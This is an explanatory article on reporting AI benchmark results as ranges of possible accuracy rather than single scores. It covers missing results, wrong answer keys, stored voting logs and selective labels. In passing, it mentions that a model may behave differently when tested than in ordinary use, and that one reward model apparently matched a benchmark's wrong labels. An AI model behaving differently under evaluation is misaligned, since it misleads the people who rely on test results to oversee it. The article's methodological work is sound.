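# Reporting AI Evaluation Results as Feasible Sets Rather Than Single Scores

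## What a benchmark score leaves undetermined

A benchmark is a fixed collection of test items, such as exam questions or programming tasks, that developers and independent testers use to compare AI models. The model produces an output for each item. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another language model, marks the output correct or incorrect, usually by checking it against an answer key. The score is usually the share of items marked correct. Companies publish these scores when they release a model, and buyers and researchers use them to choose between models. Some developers' safety policies also require stronger safeguards for a model that scores above a set threshold.

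Readers of a score generally want to know the model's accuracy, the share of items it actually gets right. The score is sometimes poor evidence of accuracy. A few items may have gone unmarked, the answer key may contain mistakes, or the grader may have misjudged some outputs. More than one value of accuracy is then consistent with the same records, but a single percentage shows only one.

### A benchmark with 60 missing results

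Suppose a model gets 850 items right and 90 wrong on a 1,000-item benchmark. The other 60 have no result, perhaps because the connection timed out or a safety filter kept the question from reaching the model. Counting the 60 as failures gives a score of 850 out of 1,000, or 85.0%, while dropping them gives 850 out of 940, or 90.4%. If a safety policy set its threshold at 88%, only the second score would trigger it.

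Both evaluators' arithmetic is correct, but as measures of accuracy on all 1,000 items, their figures depend on guesses about the 60 items that produced no result. The 85.0% figure is right only if the model would have failed all 60. The 90.4% figure is right only if it would have solved about 54 of them, the same proportion as among the items that did produce a result. Without such a guess, the model could have solved anywhere from 0 to 60 of the missing items, so its accuracy could be anywhere from 85% to 91%.

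That range is the feasible set, which contains all values of a quantity compatible with the data and the stated assumptions. Econometricians call it the "identified set". Its ends are sharp bounds, meaning that narrowing them would require more data or more assumptions. It would also be true here that accuracy lies between 80% and 95%, but those bounds are not sharp, because the records already rule out both values. If all 60 items had produced a result, the feasible set would have been a single value, and accuracy would have been point-identified.

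Assumptions also narrow the set. An evaluator who assumes that the model would have solved at least half of the missing items can raise the lower bound to 88%. Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on why the results are missing. Random network failures probably affect easy and hard items alike, whereas a time limit tends to cut off the hard ones.

Whether the score is exact also depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. A customer who wants to know how often a product answers correctly, filters included, can count a blocked question as a failure, which makes 85.0% exact. But a researcher who wants to know what the underlying model can do can only narrow the score to a range.

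*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how this problem affected tests of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 in 2026. Anthropic had placed classifiers in front of the model that blocked prompts they flagged as touching on cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or AI engineering. The testing company Vals AI first let a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer the blocked prompts. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 then scored 93.18% and ranked second. When Vals AI counted the refusals as failures, it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. Neither score is Fable 5's own accuracy on the whole set, because the higher one includes Opus 4.8's answers and the lower one counts questions Fable 5 never received as wrong. The lower score is therefore only a lower bound on what the model could do. The same choice moved Fable 5's score on Vals AI's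 overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so readers cannot tell from a headline percentage how much missing results matter.

### Sampling error and partial identification

The margin of error that pollsters report is a different kind of range. It reflects sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from testing a finite number of items or runs. If the 1,000 items are a random draw from a much larger pool, another draw would have produced a somewhat different score. For a score of 85%, the usual formula gives a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 1,000), or about 1.1 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval of about ±2.2 points.

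Sampling error shrinks as the number of items grows. The range due to missing results stays as wide as before, provided that the same share of items goes missing:

| Items tested | 95% interval around a score of 85% | Items with no result | Accuracy compatible with the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.8% to 87.2% | 60 | 85% to 91% |
| 10,000 | 84.3% to 85.7% | 600 | 85% to 91% |
| 100,000 | 84.8% to 85.2% | 6,000 | 85% to 91% |

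The last column does not account for sampling error. In the bottom row, accuracy could be as high as 91% even though the confidence interval is less than half a point wide, so the interval alone would make the result look more certain than it is. This is called partial identification, which means that even unlimited data of the same kind would leave more than one value possible. Narrowing the range requires a different kind of information, such as results from rerunning the missing items or a credible assumption about them.

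The economist Charles Manski's *Acceptance speech* (2026), given on receiving a prize from the BBVA Foundation, makes the same distinction for empirical research in general. He observes that researchers measure and report statistical imprecision, which "disappears in large samples". Problems of identification come from weak data and limited understanding of the setting, and they remain however large the sample. Econometricians therefore first ask what they could learn if they knew the whole population from which the data came, and then allow for having a finite sample. A confidence set accounts for both problems by widening the feasible set to allow for sampling error.

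### Accuracy on the benchmark and accuracy beyond it

How much sampling error a score carries depends on which accuracy the evaluator means. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3, distinguishes two kinds. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the particular questions in a benchmark. Generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions, of which the benchmark's questions are a sample. NIST's announcement of the report, *New Report*, notes that evaluators often report one proportion of correct outputs without making clear which accuracy they mean.

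Benchmark accuracy concerns only the questions in the benchmark, so its uncertainty comes entirely from the model, which may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. Estimates of generalized accuracy are also uncertain because a different selection of questions might have been easier or harder. Their confidence intervals are therefore wider, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. The common shortcut of dividing the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but overly wide ones for benchmark accuracy.

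Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks and analysed the results with generalized linear mixed models, which estimate a difficulty for each question and an ability for each language model. In many cases this gave narrower intervals than simple averaging, but it required further assumptions about the data. They also separated variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, one made up of word problems about small tables and the other about whether logical arguments are valid. The models answered each table question more consistently, but the table questions differed more from one another. Benchmark accuracy on the table task can therefore be estimated with fewer repeated runs, while the estimate of generalized accuracy there depends more on which questions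 were included.

Stating which accuracy a score refers to removes one ambiguity but not the uncertainty from missing results. In the example with 1,000 items, benchmark accuracy still lies between 85% and 91%. The same two bounds apply to generalized accuracy, but each is an estimate with its own sampling error.

### From econometrics to AI evaluation

Economists computed bounds long before the subject had a name. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) traces the practice to Corrado Gini in 1921 and Ragnar Frisch in 1934, who bounded the slope of a regression line when the variables contain measurement error. In 1944, Jacob Marschak and William Andrews used economic theory to bound production functions, which relate a firm's output to its inputs. The systematic study of partial identification began with Manski's work from 1989 onwards, in which missing data was central.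 A benchmark item with no result is missing data in the same sense as a survey question that someone declined to answer, or a patient's outcome under the treatment they did not receive, which nobody can observe in any medical trial.

Manski's programme changed the order in which researchers work. The conventional method is to adopt enough assumptions to obtain a single answer and then estimate it. In partial identification, as Molinari describes it, the researcher starts with the data and almost no assumptions, works out the feasible set, and then adds assumptions one at a time, reporting how much each one shrinks the set. The result may be a single value, but that is not the goal. The purpose is to show readers how much of a conclusion comes from the data and how much from assumptions they might reject. The worry behind this approach goes back at least to 1950, when Tjalling Koopmans and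 Olav Reiersøl warned against choosing a model because it makes the quantity of interest identifiable.

These methods reached AI evaluation by several routes in 2026. In June, the econometricians Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) published *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, which examines the use of language models to label data, for instance to estimate the share of online comments that are toxic. Suppose a model labels 30% of the comments toxic. If its labels were unrelated to the truth, it would produce that 30% whatever the real share was, and the labels alone cannot rule this out. Without outside information, the feasible set for the real share therefore runs from 0 to 100%. Asking the model repeatedly does not narrow the set, and neither does asking several models, because models that share training data may share their mistakes. To narrow it, the researcher needs outside evidence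 of how often the labels are right.

In *What Does an Evaluation License?*, published in August, Qin and Tong (2026) applied the idea to claims based on past evaluations. They kept the recorded outputs fixed, varied the scoring rules, and collected every answer that a defensible set of rules could give. Their feasible sets can therefore contain claims as well as numbers. On AgentDojo, a test of whether attackers can hijack AI agents, one model was the most resistant under all the scoring rules they considered, but the order of the next two depended on the rule.

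*What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (September 2026) examines models tested on both ordinary and altered images. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 images correctly before the alteration and 70 after it. These scores determine the net loss, which is 10, but not the number of images on which the model's result changed. That number could be as low as 10, if every change was a loss, or as high as 50, if there were 30 losses and 20 gains. The bounds come from work by Wassily Hoeffding and Maurice Fréchet in the 1940s and early 1950s on what two separate totals imply about their overlap. In practice, the bounds can be very wide. On one of the paper's datasets, the published accuracies, even broken down by image category, left a range of about 28 percentage points for the share of changed results, when the actual share was about 14%.

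### Where the ranges come from

Missing results are the simplest source of a range of possible scores, and evaluation logs that lack the detail needed to rescore an answer have a similar effect. Answer keys contain errors, so a grader who follows the key can still mark a right answer wrong, or the reverse. Google DeepMind lists incorrect labels among its reasons for building SimpleQA Verified, a 1,000-question revision of an earlier test of factual knowledge. Graders, including language models, also make mistakes, and evaluators seldom know the exact error rates. The score depends on the specification, meaning the complete set of choices about prompt, tools, scoring rule and averaging rule, and several specifications may be equally defensible. A test may measure something other than the quantity of interest, for example when a model behaves differently in testing than in ordinary use. Sampling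 error adds to the uncertainty from all of these sources.

### Current reporting practice

Publishing feasible sets for AI evaluations is a proposal, and recent model announcements still give single numbers. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, compares six models on dozens of benchmarks and gives one figure for each model on each benchmark. Astra, for example, scores 96.0% on GPQA Diamond and 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. According to a note, the scores are "the maximum at any effort", so each is a model's best result among several settings. A footnote adds that on one health benchmark, OpenAI let Claude Opus 5 answer where Claude Fable 5.1 refused. The announcement does not show how much the score would change if the refusals were handled differently.

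The results table in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) likewise has one percentage per model and benchmark. According to the accompanying method note, *Model Evaluation*, the company averages several trials on smaller benchmarks to reduce variance. This lowers sampling error but does not address the other sources of a range. Independent testers also mostly report single scores. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives that model, released in November 2026, an index score of 65, and indicates how refused prompts were treated only through the words "Default Fallback" in the model's label.

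When ranges are reported, they usually cover sampling error. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) reports a rating of 1,271 for Fable 5.2 on a leaderboard for building interactive 3D scenes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1,246 to 1,297. Reporting even this kind of range is not yet standard. When NIST asked for comments on draft guidance for automated benchmarks in early 2026, its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

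## Items with no result and logs with missing detail

The range of 85% to 91% in the 1,000-item example comes from a formula that works for any evaluation with missing results. Manski published it in 1989 for a problem in which a researcher interviews a random sample of homeless people and wants to know what share of them have a home six months later, but can find only some of them by then. An evaluator has the same problem when some benchmark items crashed or never ran.

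### The worst-case range

Let r be the share of items that produced a result, and p the share of those that the model got right. Let q be the share of the remaining items that the model would have got right. Accuracy on the whole benchmark is a weighted average:

accuracy = r × p + (1 − r) × q

The evaluator knows r and p, but the records contain no information about q, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Setting q to 0 gives the lower bound, rp, and setting it to 1 gives the upper bound, rp + (1 − r). In the example, r is 0.94 and p is 850/940, so the bounds are 0.85 and 0.85 + 0.06 = 0.91.

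These are called worst-case bounds because they assume nothing about the missing data. They are also sharp, because a model that would have failed all 60 missing items and one that would have solved them all could leave identical records. Molinari gives a general proof. The width of the range is 1 − r, whatever the score, so an evaluator who wants a range no wider than one percentage point needs results for at least 99% of the items.

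Someone who needs a single number but has no credible assumption can use the midpoint, which is 88% here. Manski (2022), in *Inference with Imputed Data*, notes that the midpoint minimizes the largest possible error. The midpoint is off by at most 3 points here, whereas 85.0% could be 6 points too low and 90.4% could be 5.4 points too high.

### What each assumption adds

Any assumption about the missing results amounts to a restriction on q. The table applies several to the 60 missing items.

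| Assumption about the 60 items | Values allowed for q | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 85.0% to 91.0% |
| The model would have failed them all | 0 | 85.0% |
| They are missing at random | p | 90.4% |
| They are no easier than the scored items | 0 to p | 85.0% to 90.4% |
| They are no harder than the scored items | p to 1 | 90.4% to 91.0% |
| 40 are missing at random, and the other 20 could be anything | 0.60 to 0.94 | 88.6% to 90.6% |

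The 90.4% figure assumes that the model would have solved the missing items at the same rate as the scored ones. This assumption is usually called "missing at random". Manski calls it untestable. No pattern in the 940 results could contradict it, because it concerns only the missing results. Support for it has to come from knowing why those results are missing.

The assumption that missing items are no easier than scored ones is weaker, because it specifies only the direction of any difference in difficulty. It is also untestable, but often easier to defend. It narrows the range from a width of 1 − r to (1 − r) × p, so it helps most when the score is low. In the example it removes only 0.6 of the 6 points, but it would remove 4.8 for a model that solved 20% of its scored items.

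An evaluator can also assume that results are missing at random only among similar items. Suppose the benchmark has 500 easy items and 500 hard ones. All the easy items were scored, and the model solved 490. Only 440 of the hard items were scored, and the model solved 360. The totals are still 940 items scored and 850 solved. But all 60 missing items are hard, and the model solved 81.8% of the scored hard items, so the estimate falls from 90.4% to 89.9%. This assumption is more plausible than assuming that results are missing at random across all items, though it needs some scored items in every group.

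The last row of the table covers a mixture of causes. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (2024) derives ranges for treatment effects when some outcomes are missing for reasons connected with the outcome itself (informative missingness) and others are not. An upper limit on the share of informative cases narrows the worst-case range. For a benchmark, error logs can supply that limit. If they show that a network outage caused 40 of the 60 failures, only the other 20 need worst-case assumptions.

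A common alternative is imputation, which fills the gaps with constructed values. The statistician Donald Rubin recommended drawing several sets of values at random from a model of the missing data, so that people who receive the completed dataset can analyse it with their usual tools. Manski objects that the answer is only as good as the model. More draws bring the average closer to the model's prediction, which may be wrong. He cites the US Census Bureau, which fills most gaps in its housing survey by copying an answer from a similar household and admits that it "does not know how close the imputed values are to the actual values".

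### Why the results are missing

The assumption that results are "missing at random" is most plausible for crashes, provided that the crashes had nothing to do with what the model was doing. *Propensity Inference* (2026), a study of how a language model's surroundings affect its behaviour, shows how to support this assumption. About 6% of its samples failed. Over 95% of the error messages came from external infrastructure, such as fetching the key that gives access to a model, and the failures came in bursts during which every new run failed. The researchers inferred that most of the failed runs had stopped before the model produced any output, so the failures were unlikely to have depended on the outcome.

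The same study lists patterns that would have undermined this argument. A particular action by the model might crash the test environment, or longer outputs might make requests more likely to fail. Even failures that were equally likely at any moment would be a problem if long runs tended to end differently from short ones, because a long run is more likely to be interrupted by a failure.

Published papers differ in how they treat runs that end without a result. *Group of Skills* (2026), which tests ways of supplying AI agents with stored skills, excludes runs lost to infrastructure failures and counts timeouts as task failures. *SpatialBench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that analyse biological data, also counts crashes as failures and calls this "conservative".

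Counting crashes as failures gives the lower bound on accuracy, which is cautious if the worry is overstating what a model can do. On a test of dangerous capabilities, the worry is understating it, so the cautious figure is the upper bound. Counting crashes as failures is also not cautious when comparing models, since a model would look worse just because its runs happened to crash more often.

A timeout, like a blocked question, is a failure for a user who needs an answer within the time limit, but a missing result for a researcher who wants to know what the model could do with more time. In the researcher's case, it is natural to assume that the timed-out items are no easier than the scored ones, because time limits mostly cut off harder tasks.

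*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of the failed trials it examined on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, had run out of time. The paper also compares harnesses, which are the software that connects a model to its tools. It reports a gap of 20 percentage points between harnesses running GPT 5.4, which closed with a longer time limit.

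Refusals and blocked prompts are harder to handle because safety filters select questions by content. The biology questions a filter blocks may be more technical than the ones it lets through, so treating the two groups as similar may be wrong. Even the directional assumption that the blocked questions are harder for the model is open to doubt. If the filter blocks every biology question, there are no scored ones for comparison, so the range for that topic is 0 to 100%.

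When some items were never run, what can be assumed about their results depends on how the evaluator chose which items to run. If the evaluator ran a random subset to save money, the rest are missing at random, and only sampling error remains. If the items were run from easiest to hardest and the budget ran out partway through, the missing items are at least as hard as the scored ones. If someone chose which items to run after seeing early results, the worst-case range is the safest one to report.

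Rerunning failed items is better than assuming their results, but it does not always work. In *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026), 23 of 135 trials in which language models acted as judges produced no usable observations. The researchers replaced four other defective trials, two of them with a longer time limit, which left 112 usable trials. The share of all 135 trials with a given result therefore has a worst-case range 17 percentage points wide. The paper acknowledges that its checks cover the observed failures and not "the unobserved responses that successful requests might have produced".

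### When a decision determines which outcomes are seen

Some missing results cannot be recovered by a rerun. When a judge detains an arrested person, nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Similarly, a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and an employer never learns how a rejected candidate would have performed (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025, *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*). Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It arises whenever someone uses past human decisions to test whether an algorithm would have decided better.

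The assumption that outcomes are missing at random is rarely credible here, because judges detain the people they consider risky, partly because of things they notice in court that never enter the data. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) point out that the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and that a figure computed only from observed outcomes may overstate accuracy.

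Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, studied the problem in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges there either release an arrested person without a deposit or set cash bail. In a random half of 1,891 first-arrest cases, the judge saw the recommendation of a risk-scoring algorithm. In the other half the judge decided alone, but the researchers still knew what the algorithm would have recommended:

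| Judge deciding alone | Algorithm recommends release | Algorithm recommends cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge releases | 510 cases | 195 cases |
| Judge sets cash bail | 89 cases | 149 cases |

The researchers counted a decision as correct if it released someone who would stay out of trouble, or set bail for someone who would not. They could not observe how the 238 people in the bottom row would have behaved if released without a deposit.

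Much of this gap does not affect a comparison between the judge and the algorithm. In the 149 cases where both chose bail and the 510 where both chose release, they were either both right or both wrong, so these cases add nothing to the difference between their error rates. In the 195 cases where only the algorithm recommended bail, the judge released the person, and the outcome shows which decision was right. Only the 89 cases where the judge set bail against the algorithm's recommendation remain uncertain. The judge could have been wrong in all of them, or the algorithm could have, so the possible values for the difference in error rates span 2 × 89/943, or about 19 percentage points. Fewer such disagreements would narrow this range, and with none it would shrink to a single value.

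Computing a range for each error rate and then subtracting would give a much wider range for the difference. Each rate is uncertain by 238/943, or about 25 percentage points, so the difference would appear uncertain by about 50. This calculation lets the 149 people for whom both decision-makers chose bail count as harmless when judging one decision-maker and dangerous when judging the other. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024) prove in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* that bounding the difference directly removes this extra uncertainty for several measures of performance, including accuracy. They applied both methods to about 48,000 synthetic patient records modelled on a real healthcare programme, adding an assumption about how far unrecorded information could have influenced past decisions. On one error measure, the direct range showed that the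 algorithm alone did worse than staff working with it in every patient group but one. Subtracting separate ranges showed which did worse only for patients aged 65 and over.

Ben-Michael and colleagues narrowed their ranges further by using both halves of the trial, and found that the algorithm alone would have set unnecessary bail substantially more often than the judge did. Its overall error rate for new violent crime was also significantly higher than the judge's. Meta's language model Llama 3, given the same information about each person, was likewise harsher than the judge. These are interim results from about 40% of the cases enrolled in the trial.

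Randomisation also allowed an exact comparison between judges with and without the recommendation. On average, the two halves contain the same share of people who would behave well if released. If judges in one half release more of those people, they set unnecessary bail for correspondingly fewer, so the difference in error rates can be calculated even though neither half's error rate is known. The recommendations made no significant difference to the judges' errors.

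Variation among human decision-makers can also narrow the range. Suppose a court assigns cases to judges at random, and a strict judge releases 60% of defendants while a lenient one releases 90%. The strict judge's cases leave a 40-point range for the share who would reoffend if released, while the lenient judge's leave a 10-point range. Since both judges see the same mix of people, the narrower range applies to both judges' defendants. Chen, Li and Mao use this idea to bound a classifier's error rate.

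### Majority voting over stored answers

Even a log with a result for every item can leave a range of possible values for the quantity of interest, if it omits a detail that the quantity depends on. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) studies this problem for self-consistency, a method where a model answers the same question several times and returns its most frequent answer. Evaluators often store a pool of answers to each question and later work out how accurate voting would be with different numbers of votes, but many logs record only whether each answer was right or wrong.

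Suppose a pool holds 20 answers, of which 8 are correct and identical, and the evaluator draws 9 at random and takes the most common answer. If the 12 wrong answers are all the same, the correct answer wins only when it makes up at least 5 of the 9 draws, which happens 20.5% of the time. If the 12 wrong answers are all different, the correct answer wins whenever it is drawn at least twice. If it is drawn once, there is a nine-way tie, which it wins one time in nine. Voting accuracy in this second case is 97.8%. A log that records only whether each answer was right would show 8 right and 12 wrong in both cases.

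These two cases give the sharp bounds on accuracy, 20.5% and 97.8%. Every other arrangement falls between them because merging two groups of wrong answers can only create a stronger alternative to the correct answer, and splitting a group can only weaken one.

The number of answer options can also narrow the range. On a multiple-choice question with four options, the 12 wrong answers can take at most three different values, and the correct answer does best when they split evenly, four to each. The upper bound then drops to 70.3%. With only two options, all the wrong answers must agree, so voting accuracy is exactly 20.5%.

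The other is the number of abstentions, which are outputs with no valid answer. An abstention uses up one of the nine draws without adding a vote. If the log does not distinguish abstentions from wrong answers, all 12 might be abstentions, and the correct answer would win whenever the evaluator drew it at least once.

Gui and colleagues measured the effect on SuperGPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level questions, using 80 stored answers per question from each of four model configurations:

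| What the log keeps for each question | Width of the range for accuracy with 9 votes |
|---|---|
| Right or wrong for each answer | 16.3 to 33.5 points |
| The above and the number of abstentions | 11.4 to 21.5 points |
| The above and the number of answer options | 7.8 to 14.0 points |
| The count of every distinct answer | 0 |

With only right-or-wrong marks, the ranges are about as wide as the differences in accuracy between the four configurations. Adding the two counts narrows the ranges by a median of 57.4%.

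Some evaluators count a question as solved only if more than half of the votes are correct, which they can check from right-or-wrong marks alone. With an odd number of votes, this gives the lower bound on voting accuracy. Across 104 combinations of model and task, true voting accuracy was a median of 5.8 points higher, because a correct answer can win with fewer than half the votes when the wrong votes are split among different answers.

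Evaluators also want to know whether extra votes are worthwhile. Subtracting the accuracy range for 9 votes from the range for 17 gives too wide a range for the change, for the same reason as in the bail example. In the 20-answer pool, accuracy with 17 votes could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, so subtraction allows a drop of up to 97.8 points. That drop would require the wrong answers to be all different when 9 are drawn and all the same when 17 are drawn, although both draws come from the same pool. The change is actually −20.5 points if the wrong answers are all the same and +2.2 if they are all different. An even split among three wrong answers gives +29.7, so checking only the two extreme cases is not enough.

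Gui and colleagues therefore compute the change directly under every arrangement that fits the log and report the smallest and largest values. On SuperGPQA, this direct method narrows the range for the average change when votes increase from 9 to 17 by a median of 77.7%. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, subtraction gives a range of −7.7 to +9.8 points, while the direct method gives −1.0 to +2.9. The direct method establishes whether extra votes help or hurt for 25.1% of model-question pairs, compared with 1.9% for subtraction.

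Evaluators normally choose one number of votes for a whole benchmark, so they need to know whether the average change is positive or negative. Even the narrower ranges seldom show this. They include zero for all four SuperGPQA configurations and for 13 of 14 further sets of stored answers. The true average changes on SuperGPQA are only 0.2 to 0.6 points, too small to distinguish from zero with these ranges.

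### What logs should keep

To calculate voting accuracy exactly, an evaluator need only store how many times each distinct answer occurred. Gui and colleagues provide an algorithm for this calculation that was faster than averaging 2,000 random draws in 14 of 15 tests. They recommend that benchmark publishers release these counts, or report ranges where the counts are unavailable. Publishing counts without the original text can also avoid licensing problems, and the researchers did this for one dataset whose licence they could not confirm.

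Counts depend on how the software decides that two answers are the same, so the log should include that rule. On one mathematics question, four correct outputs gave the answer as 11/2 and nine gave it as 5.5. The software treated these as different answers, which split the correct vote. How the software counts invalid outputs can matter much more. In one set of older model outputs, counting them as a single shared wrong answer instead of as abstentions lowered voting accuracy from 68.3% to 19.2%. An evaluator who privately keeps the raw outputs can recount them under another rule.

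When an item has no result, the most useful thing to record is the reason, with separate codes for crashes, timeouts, refusals and items never run. The time of each failure and any output produced before it are also worth keeping, since *Propensity Inference* used such evidence to argue that its failures were harmless. Random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's random choices, also belong in the log. None of the sources that Gui and colleagues used had recorded seeds, so nobody can check from those logs whether the stored answers were independent of one another. They would need to be independent to predict how voting performs on fresh answers.

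## Benchmarks with wrong answer keys

If the answer key has mistakes, the accuracy computed from a log can be wrong even when the log contains a result for every item. On an item with a wrong key, a model is marked wrong for giving the right answer and marked right for a mistake that matches the key.

### The range for a given share of wrong keys

Suppose a model scores 85% on 1,000 items, each with exactly one right answer, but the answer key is wrong for 50 items and nobody knows which. The model's true accuracy is lowest if all 50 are among the 850 items marked correct, because it then got those 50 wrong and answered only 800 correctly. Its accuracy is highest if all 50 are among the 150 items marked incorrect and it gave the right answer to each, for a total of 900. The feasible set for its accuracy therefore runs from 80% to 90%.

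For a score s and a share e of wrong keys, the sharp bounds are:

lowest accuracy = s − min(e, s)

highest accuracy = 1 − |1 − s − e|

The minimum in the first formula only keeps accuracy from falling below zero. The second formula equals s + e as long as there are no more wrong keys than items marked incorrect. Any extra wrong keys must belong to items marked correct, where the model matched the wrong key and so gave a wrong answer. If the example had 200 wrong keys, 150 could account for all the items marked incorrect, but the other 50 would belong to items that were marked correct and that the model got wrong. The model would then have solved 800 + 150 items, or 95%.

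Evaluators often know only that the share of wrong keys is at most e. Because smaller shares are also possible, the range runs from s − e to s + e, cut off at 0 and 100%.

| Score | Share of wrong keys | Accuracy if the share is exact | Accuracy if the share is an upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 5% | 80% to 90% | 80% to 90% |
| 85% | 20% | 65% to 95% | 65% to 100% |
| 98.8% | 10.8% | 88.0% to 90.4% | 88.0% to 100% |

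When 5% of the keys are wrong, as in the first row, the range is ten points wide, twice as wide as it would be if 5% of the results were missing. Knowing which keys are wrong narrows the range, even if nobody knows the right answers. If an auditor identifies the 50 items with wrong keys, and the model matched the key on 20 of them, the model certainly got those 20 wrong. Only the other 30 remain uncertain, so its accuracy is between 83% and 86%.

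### A score outside its own feasible set

The last row of the table describes a real benchmark, RVL-CDIP, which consists of 400,000 scanned pages from litigation against American tobacco companies. A classifier must sort the pages into 16 categories such as letter, invoice and résumé. The model LayoutLLM has the highest published score, 98.8%. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports a check of every page, which found about 10.5% of the labels to be wrong. If the test set had the same share of wrong labels, LayoutLLM's accuracy would lie between 88.3% and 90.7%. The test set actually has 4,317 wrong labels among 40,000 pages, or 10.8%, so the range is 88.0% to 90.4%.

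The published score lies well above both ranges. A perfect classifier would have scored only 89.2%. LayoutLLM disagreed with the label on only 480 test pages, so it must have agreed with at least 3,837 of the 4,317 faulty labels. A score exceeds every value in its feasible set whenever the share of wrong keys is more than twice the share of items marked incorrect.

LayoutLLM could match so many faulty labels because the training pages contain the same kinds of error. Across the corpus, for example, 84% of the pages whose "letter" label was corrected were really memos. Larson and Leach trained another model, LayoutLMv3, on the original labels. On the test pages whose labels they had corrected, the model chose the original, wrong category 75.8% of the time and the corrected one 15.7% of the time. Identification codes stamped on the pages during the litigation also helped models guess labels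 that the content did not support.

Models may reproduce a benchmark's wrong labels because they saw the benchmark during training. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that one reward model, a type of model that scores other models' outputs, agreed with 78% of the wrong labels the audit detected, compared with 38% for its peers. The paper describes this as consistent with exposure to the benchmark or over-optimization for it.

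### Items with several right answers or none

The range of 88.0% to 90.4% assumes that every page belongs to exactly one category. Most of the faulty test labels break that assumption:

| Fault in the label | Test pages |
|---|---|
| A different category is right | 1,166 |
| No category fits | 2,511 |
| Several categories fit, including the one in the key | 640 |

When several answers are right and the key lists only one, the score can be too low but not too high, because any output that matches the key is right. When no answer is right, the evaluator has to decide what accuracy means. One option is to drop such items. Larson and Leach's corrected test set omits the pages in the last two rows and another 402 that the reviewers could not settle, leaving 36,446 pages. On those pages, LayoutLLM made at least 1,166 − 480 = 686 errors and at most 1,166 + 480 = 1,646, so its accuracy is between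 95.5% and 98.1%.

The 98.8% score is still too high, but most of the apparent fall to around 90% came from pages with no right category. Whether those pages should count depends on how the score will be used. A company that sorts its incoming mail will receive documents that fit no category, and filing them as letters is a mistake. A researcher who wants to know how well a model tells letters from memos can leave them out.

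Another option for unanswerable items is to make "no answer" the right answer. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes an audit of MedCalc, a set of medical calculations, in which automated reviewers flagged 279 of 1,047 test labels as likely errors. For items with no answer, the paper proposes changing the key to "N/A" and telling models that abstaining may be correct. This keeps the items, but the benchmark then also tests whether a model notices that a question is unanswerable.

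### Contaminated and corrupted data

All the bounds so far allow the wrong keys to fall anywhere. Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*, showed how much bounds depend on that assumption. Earlier work on robust statistics looked for estimates that data errors would not greatly affect, whereas Horowitz and Manski asked which values remain possible given the data. They call data contaminated if the errors are statistically independent of the true values, and corrupted if the errors may be related to them. The range from s − e to s + e is the bound for corrupted data. Chen and colleagues place their bounds, which concern errors by language-model graders, in the same family.

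For a benchmark, contamination would mean that the model is right equally often on items with wrong keys and items with correct ones. In the example with 50 wrong keys, a model that matched none of them solved 850 of the other 950 items, or 89.5%. Under contamination, it would also be right on about 89% of the 50 items with wrong keys. Those answers would be marked wrong, leaving at most five or six items where it could have matched the wrong key. Its accuracy is then between 88.9% and 89.5%, a range of less than one point instead of ten.

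This assumption is often false. It implies that no model can score above 1 − e, but LayoutLLM did. Wrong labels are also unevenly spread in RVL-CDIP, where 31.3% of letters and 1.5% of résumés are mislabeled.

A common way to build a difficult benchmark is to keep only the items that current models fail. This can increase the share of items with wrong keys, because models also "fail" items whose key is wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this on 50,000 images from ImageNet, an object-recognition benchmark that people have relabeled twice. According to the more recent relabeling, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Among the images on which all 66 classifiers in one group were marked wrong, 61% had wrong labels, and another 26% had a correct label but showed several labeled objects.

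Guo also examined ImageNet-Hard, whose builders selected images by this method. Of its images from ImageNet, 32% have no correct label among the accepted answers. The share is about 10% in ImageNet-A, where people picked out clear pictures of single objects after the same kind of selection. Even a large share of wrong keys may not change a score much. When Guo rescored models on the ImageNet part of ImageNet-Hard using the objects people had found in each image, the best model's accuracy changed by only one point.

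### What audits of other benchmarks found

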